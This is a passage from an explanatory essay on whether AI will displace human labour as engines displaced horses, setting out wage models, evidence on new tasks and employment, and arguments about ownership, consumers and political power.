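| Effective machinery (AK) | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
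| 1 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 121 | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% |

Workers' share of output nearly disappears while their wage rises fiftyfold. The elasticity of substitution in this formula is 2, close to Tabarrok's figure for high-skilled and low-skilled workers. In the model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity between labour and AI exceeds 1, but the wage has a different threshold, so it can rise while the labour share falls. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence that wages will soon fall.

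If people and machines are perfect substitutes, output is AK + BL, where K is the number of machines and L the number of workers. The wage is then B, the output of one worker, however many machines there are. More machines can lower the wage in this setting only if there are also decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling both workers and machines less than doubles output. Fixed land would have this effect, but Trammell considers the effect weak at present because natural resources receive only a small share of income. Barnett commented under the post that these conditions were almost exactly his own.

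Trammell also describes how wages could fall without a shortage of land. Owners of capital can invest in robots that work alone or in equipment that people use, and they choose whichever earns more. As robots improve, owners move capital from equipment to robots, which leaves each worker with less equipment.

In his formula for this case, with α = 1/3 as before, the wage is proportional to B/√A, where A now measures how productive the robots are and B measures the technology that makes workers more productive. If the robots become a hundred times more productive and nothing else changes, the wage falls to a tenth of its level. To keep the wage steady, B would have to grow half as fast as A. Trammell told Barnett that he might be the more pessimistic of the two because of this effect. Of these models, this one is the closest to the horses' experience, since inventors kept improving tractors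 while the work a horse could do in a day stayed much the same.

Theory alone cannot settle which case will apply. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the field, Trammell and Korinek conclude that wages may rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

### Cheaper goods

A low wage would matter less if the cost of living also fell. Mokyr and colleagues expect cheap goods and free automated services to give many people a rising standard of living. DeLong points out in an Equitable Growth article that the same reasoning applies to the oats, apples and grooming that horses needed. Feed became cheaper as tractors spread, but farmers still gave up their horses.

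Smith (2024), an economics blogger, argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that food was a smaller problem for horses than the urban land needed for stables and the time people needed to look after them, both of which became too valuable to spend on horses.

The fall in human wages that Barnett describes already accounts for cheaper goods, because his model measures wages in the goods they can buy. A tenfold fall therefore means that a worker can buy a tenth as much. Cheaper goods would help further only if the things people need to live became cheaper faster than output in general.

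Food and housing may not get cheaper, because they need land and energy, which computers also use. Barnett imagines so many AI workers that they push up the price of land until a person's wage no longer buys enough food. Horses faced less of this problem because the fall in their numbers freed land that had grown their feed.

### Scarce computing power

Smith's main argument is that AI needs computing power and people do not. However much computing power there is, its owners have to choose what to use it for. In his example, a certain amount produces $1,000 of value when used for an hour's medical appointment and $2,000 when used for electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 in an hour. AI produces five times as much value as the doctor in the appointment, but the computing power produces even more in engineering, so the doctor keeps the job.

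This case is like that of the farmer with only one tractor. Suppose instead that companies can supply the same amount of computing power for $100. They will add computing power until AI does both jobs, and competition will push the price of an AI appointment towards $100. If an hour with the human doctor is worth a fifth as much as an AI appointment, the doctor can charge about $20.

Smith's reply to this kind of objection is that the abundance of AI does not matter, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more AI, so AI's time becomes ever more valuable in its best uses. He also doubts that computing power will become so easy to produce, because the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years.

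A May 2026 post on Econlib adds that computing may be approaching physical limits. It cites a 280-fold fall between 2022 and 2024 in the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. It estimates that shrinking transistors from today's spacing of about 48 nanometres to the width of a carbon atom would fit only 140 times as many on a chip. But 140 is the ratio of the two lengths, and the number of transistors that fit on a flat chip rises with the square of that ratio, to about 20,000 times as many. Transistors also did not shrink nearly enough in two years to explain a 280-fold fall in cost. Much of the fall must have come from better models and software, which the width of an atom does not limit.

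Computing power for the best models is still scarce. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they used leading models, but billions if they used efficient open models. By Smith's argument, people are therefore best protected in work that only the most demanding models can do.

Restrepo (2025) formally models scarce computing power in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that AI can do all useful work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit but is finite at any moment. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and logistics as possible examples. He calls other work, perhaps the arts or hospitality, supplementary.

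In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people. The number of people is limited, so any bottleneck left only to them would hold back everything else as computing power grew. This holds even though comparative advantage might suggest leaving some of that work entirely to people. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human because automating it would not be worth the computing power.

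If all work is a bottleneck and everyone has the same skills, output becomes A(Q + cH). Q is the amount of computing power, H is the number of people, c is the computing power needed to do one person's work, and A is what a unit of computing power produces. The wage is A times c, the value of the computing power that a worker saves. The horse's $0.80 comes from the same calculation, with a fifth of a tractor-day in place of c.

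More computing power raises output but leaves this wage unchanged. Once AI has 99 times the capacity of all human workers combined, labour receives 1 per cent of income, and its share keeps falling towards zero as computing power grows. Restrepo supports Smith's claim that human work keeps a positive value, but not his suggestion that pay could keep rising as society gets richer, because the cost of automation limits what people can earn even in supplementary work.

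The model also implies that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. If they did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more. Wages can still fall for people with particular skills.

The result depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. People in such a zone would also need land, energy and equipment, and would have to pay as much for them as AI companies do. Wages can fall for this reason in Barnett's and Trammell's models. Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AI would help expand the supply of land and energy.

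This outcome could arrive gradually or abruptly. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate work gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, each advance can cause a sudden drop in pay for the workers it affects. Pay always drops suddenly when AI becomes able to do the last task that needed a particular skill, because workers with that skill have no other task to move to.

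Smith qualified his argument when he reposted it in 2026. He stressed that good jobs for everyone are possible but not guaranteed, and that they depend on limits that apply to AI but not to people. Energy and land are not such limits, because people need them too, and Smith now favours laws to stop data centres from using too much of either.

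## What people have that horses lacked

In *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015), Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that Leontief overlooked several differences between people and horses. People can do things that machines cannot, and they want each other's company. They can also own property, vote and revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee still see "a real possibility" that human labour will decline as horse labour did, and think that property and votes would then matter more than ever.

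### Learning new tasks

Most economists would start with new kinds of work. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016) describe a race between two processes in *The race between machines and humans*, a plain-language account of a model they published in full two years later. Machines take over existing tasks, while new technology creates tasks that people are at first better placed to do. The railway replaced the stagecoach but also created work for engineers, repairers, conductors and a new class of managers. They answer Leontief by arguing that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new and complex work.

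The history of the horse fits this fairly well. Railways gave horses more work, but it was the same pulling and carrying as before.

Acemoglu and Restrepo also studied 330 American occupations. Employment grew about 5 per cent faster over a decade in occupations where the share of new job titles was 10 percentage points higher at the start. They calculate that this extra growth accounts for about half of the 17.5 per cent rise in US employment between 1980 and 2007. The calculation may overstate the effect of new tasks, because occupations that are already growing tend to split into specialisms with new names.

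In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the race between automation and new tasks partly corrects itself. Automation lowers wages, which makes it more profitable to invent new tasks for people, and the economy eventually returns to its old balance. It doesn't return if inventing automation has become permanently easier than inventing new tasks.

AI could undermine people's advantage in learning new tasks, because a machine that learns as quickly as a person can take those tasks too. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, notes that the optimistic result for workers depends heavily on the economy continuing to create tasks that suit people better than machines. In his own models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and their wages fall to zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise predicts that people's comparative advantage will narrow to two shrinking areas, physical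 work and work whose results are hard to measure.

In 2015, Brynjolfsson and McAfee listed the advantages people still had over machines. No robot could sort a bowl of coins as well as a child or clear a table as well as a busboy. People also had more common sense, could set goals and work out how to reach them, and were better at coming up with useful ideas. They thought machines were unlikely to take over from human labour within a decade, and it did not happen.

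The mental half of their list is less convincing now, though. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, estimates that about ten people with AI could do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did when he ran it with a staff of about 35. He thinks AI could do 95 per cent of his junior job there under President Clinton.

In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether people have an advantage in ideas. Participants designed computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. For other games, an AI wrote a single set of instructions without testing the result. In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for an AI-designed game and 37 cents for one designed by a person. Professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators also did worse than the AI, although they had expected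 to beat it by 17 cents. Buyers rated the AI's games as more creative too. The study used short sessions and one kind of product, so a designer with months to work might do better.

People have kept more of their lead over machines in physical work. But Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people and haven't replaced cleaners only because they cost too much. In such cases people's advantage is that they are cheaper, as horses once were compared with early tractors.

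Jobs also consist of many tasks. Ten years ago, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet demand for radiologists has risen, partly because the population is ageing. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with a patient's history, judge urgency and explain results. Furman similarly thinks AI could not have replaced him as head of the Council, because he spent most of his time in meetings, briefing the president and testifying to Congress.

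Farmers kept horses beside their first tractors for the same reason, but only until tractors could do the rest of the work.

### What the employment figures can settle

Leontief's forecast of rising unemployment has failed so far. When he wrote his 1982 essay, the American rate was passing 10 per cent, and he saw it climbing from one business cycle to the next. It has since fallen below 5.5 per cent several times, and in November 2026 it was 4.0 per cent.

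US unemployment fell in November even though the number of jobs dropped by 6,000, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. The rate fell because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent. One economist whom Rainey quotes saw the same report as a sign of full employment, with hardly anyone left to hire. These figures don't measure AI's effect. The unemployment rate is also a poor test of Leontief's fear, because it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

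In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records and found no displacement by AI across the economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in less exposed occupations grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed group is therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

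Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. The decline of the horse began similarly, with breeders cutting back years before farmers gave up their teams. The resemblance is suggestive at best. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that their figures don't establish a cause, and that the gap shrinks once they account for education and is smaller in national surveys than in their payroll data.

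High employment cannot refute the comparison, because horse numbers also kept growing despite the railway. Brynjolfsson and McAfee imagine someone in the early 1900s citing that growth to warn against a "lump of equine labor fallacy". The warning would have seemed sound until engines could do practically everything a horse did. The forty years of continued employment since Leontief wrote are evidence against his timing, but there was no general substitute for people during that period.

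Employment figures can never count against the comparison if its defenders can treat every good year as another 1910. A better test is whether people keep filling new occupations even as AI becomes able to learn them. If they do, Acemoglu and Restrepo's answer holds.

### Being served by people

Brynjolfsson and McAfee think the strongest reason that human labour won't disappear soon is that people want to deal with other people. Audiences go to plays and matches to see human ability, and regulars choose a bar partly for its hospitality. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Susskind notes that the game has since become more popular than ever because spectators want to watch people play. A dying patient may want someone to share their feelings. AI can already understand feelings well, but Susskind thinks it cannot share them without being conscious.

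In *What will be scarce?*, Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, roughly three jobs in ten. He expects the number to hold up because richer people buy more of these services. The top fifth of American households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Imas also cites Starbucks, which automated more of the work in its cafes and reduced staff, then decided this was a mistake and began hiring again.

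The 50 million is an upper limit, because it includes kitchen staff and billing clerks whom customers never meet, and many teachers and nurses who have their jobs partly because no machine can yet do the work. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) gives a much lower figure. Arts, entertainment and recreation account for 1.1 per cent of American GDP, and wages in the sector for less than 0.6 per cent.

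Trammell nevertheless shows that even a mild taste for human service could in theory dominate the economy. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human service. Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and people only 1. Prices follow the satisfaction that one more unit would bring, which drops very quickly for machine-made goods as they become plentiful. Keeping L at 1 gives these results:

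| Machine-made goods (K) | Share of spending on human service |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

With enough of everything else, people spend nearly all their money on each other.

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the formula assumes that machines only make more of the same, while inventors devise new things to want. In a comment under Imas's essay, he points out that people are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages and still spend almost none of their money on human performers. Time also limits demand, since an evening at a concert can't be spent on something else. If the alternatives become good enough, people may not want the concert even for free. He remarks that few passengers would go back to slow, bumpy horses if the rides were free.

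Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether buyers value a human maker. Imas and a co-author asked people to bid for art prints and found that being the only copy added 44 per cent to the value of human-made work but 21 per cent when AI was involved. Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for human designers of computer games. Buyers who didn't know who had designed a game would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's, and those who did know would pay 6.0 cents more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Computer games may be a poor test, since the buyer never meets the designer, and neither experiment covers nurses or teachers. Susskind adds that tastes can change, so a patient who prefers a human doctor may no longer do so once a machine is much better at diagnosis.

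People also want horses for riding, sport and company. Such demand can last even after machines take over all the work, but it supports far fewer horses than work once did.

### Customers

The economist Joshua Gans, responding on Digitopoly in 2014 to Grey's film, argued that people, unlike horses, are useful as consumers. If robots put people out of work and nobody gives them any money, the robots' owners lose customers. Some of those people would value a product at more than it costs to make, and Gans doubted that such an opportunity would go unused under capitalism. He expected governments to move money to the unemployed, because businesses and consumers would both gain.

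One of his readers replied with an example in which robots turn $1,000 of raw materials into a product worth $1,500. A person with no money cannot pay even the $1,000 that the materials cost, so there is no profitable sale to make. If the government taxes the robots' owners and gives that person the money, the owners are paying for their own sales. Other readers saw a collective action problem. Firms as a group may need customers who earn wages, but each firm does better by replacing its own workers while other firms keep paying theirs.

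Owners could also spend the money themselves, and their spending need not employ anyone. Trammell's essay lists many things a very rich owner might want without limit, such as longer life, research into new products, military equipment or land. An economy could sell all of these and grow quickly while most people bought very little.

Horses were also consumers, in a sense, but once tractors replaced them, the farmers who had grown their feed sold other crops to other buyers. Being a customer likewise protects people only if they have an income that doesn't depend on their work.

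### Owners

Brad DeLong reached the same point through "peak horse", his name for the moment in the 1910s when American horse numbers stopped growing. In *What would "peak human" look like?*, which the World Economic Forum republished in 2015, he starts, like Leontief, from the need for people to control earlier machines. He then asks what happens to people who own no property if machines no longer need human control.

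Horses could not own anything and were themselves property. Gans argues that in economic terms they were capital, like the engines that replaced them, rather than labour. Their owners bred them for profit and stopped when breeding was no longer profitable.

The comparison treats falling wages, unemployment and a shrinking population as one outcome. For horses, all three followed from the owner's finances. When a horse's work no longer covered the cost of its feed, the owner worked it less, paid less for the next one, and eventually didn't replace it. Among people, wages can fall while everyone stays in work, and unemployment can rise without wages falling much, for example where a legal minimum stops employers from offering less. Parents don't have children to sell their labour at a profit, so a fall in wages doesn't reduce the population the way a fall in horse prices reduced the number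 of horses. People who earn nothing can live well if they have another income, but large numbers of those without one can be destitute, which surplus horses seldom were for long.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore emphasize capital. People own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, so they could choose to share the income from it. At present, that wealth is very unevenly distributed. They cite an estimate that the richest 1 per cent held 48 per cent of the world's wealth in 2014, and Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a population has generally owned about 5 per cent or less. Their model for a "robot dividend" is Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly share. In 2014 it paid each of them $1,884, which is far too little to live on.

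Gans thought workers might end up owning the machines without any such policy, just as households bought washing machines rather than sending their clothes to firms that owned them. He argued that a worker would outbid an employer for a robot, because without it the worker would earn nothing.

In an invented example, a worker can outbid an employer for a robot only because human help adds to the robot's output. The robot does $100 of work a day alone and $110 with the worker's help. If the worker owns it and charges $60 a day for the pair, the employer keeps $50. If the employer buys the robot and runs it alone, the employer gets $100, which is $50 more than from hiring the pair. Owning the robot is therefore worth $60 a day to the worker and $50 to the employer. If the worker's help added nothing, the employer would keep $40 when hiring and $100 when owning, so the robot would be worth $60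 a day to both.

Even a worker who adds $10 loses the advantage if the employer can buy the robot and hire the worker for almost nothing. Several of Gans's readers objected more simply that people who have just lost their wages can't afford robots. Another replied that they could lease robots or borrow to buy them. A lender would want to know that the robot would earn enough to repay the loan, and competition from other robots would push those earnings down.

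### Voters

Brynjolfsson and McAfee note that people, unlike horses, can vote, as Leontief had already pointed out in 1979 and 1983. They disagree with him about what voters should do. Brynjolfsson and McAfee think legislatures might restrict some technologies that destroy jobs. Leontief had dismissed proposals to favour labour-intensive methods as "Luddite medicine", arguing that they would slow technical progress and cause worse trouble than unemployment. He wanted voters to redistribute income instead of restricting technology.

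Acemoglu and Restrepo's model gives a reason for some restraint on automation. Many workers earn more than they could elsewhere, perhaps because their employer pays extra to keep them motivated. An employer who automates such a job saves the whole wage, but part of that saving is only a transfer from the worker to the firm. Firms therefore automate more than is good for society. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans 2026) reprints a broader argument by Acemoglu that democratic institutions rather than experts should direct a technology important enough to reshape everyone's life.

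All of this assumes that people would keep their political power after the economy stopped needing their work. Part of that power comes from being needed. A strike hurts an employer who has no other way to get the work done, and governments that live on taxes from wages have a reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. Brynjolfsson and McAfee themselves warn that automation could concentrate wealth "and, with it, power". Trammell similarly worries that a very low labour share could leave influence over the future in few hands. One of Gans's readers predicted that billionaires would pay for propaganda against redistribution and could delay it for decades.

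Some evidence suggests that people can keep political influence without working. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are careful with their pensions. Alaskans approved their state's oil fund by two to one, although only a small part of the population works at pumping the oil. In both cases, however, the recipients live among a majority who still work, and their country's government still depends on those workers. No democracy has yet had to support most of its citizens with the income from machines that a few of them own.

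The last difference Brynjolfsson and McAfee list is that people can revolt. Horses accepted their fate without protest, and people are unlikely to be "so meek". But uprisings often succeed because soldiers and police refuse to put them down, and machines might take their jobs too.
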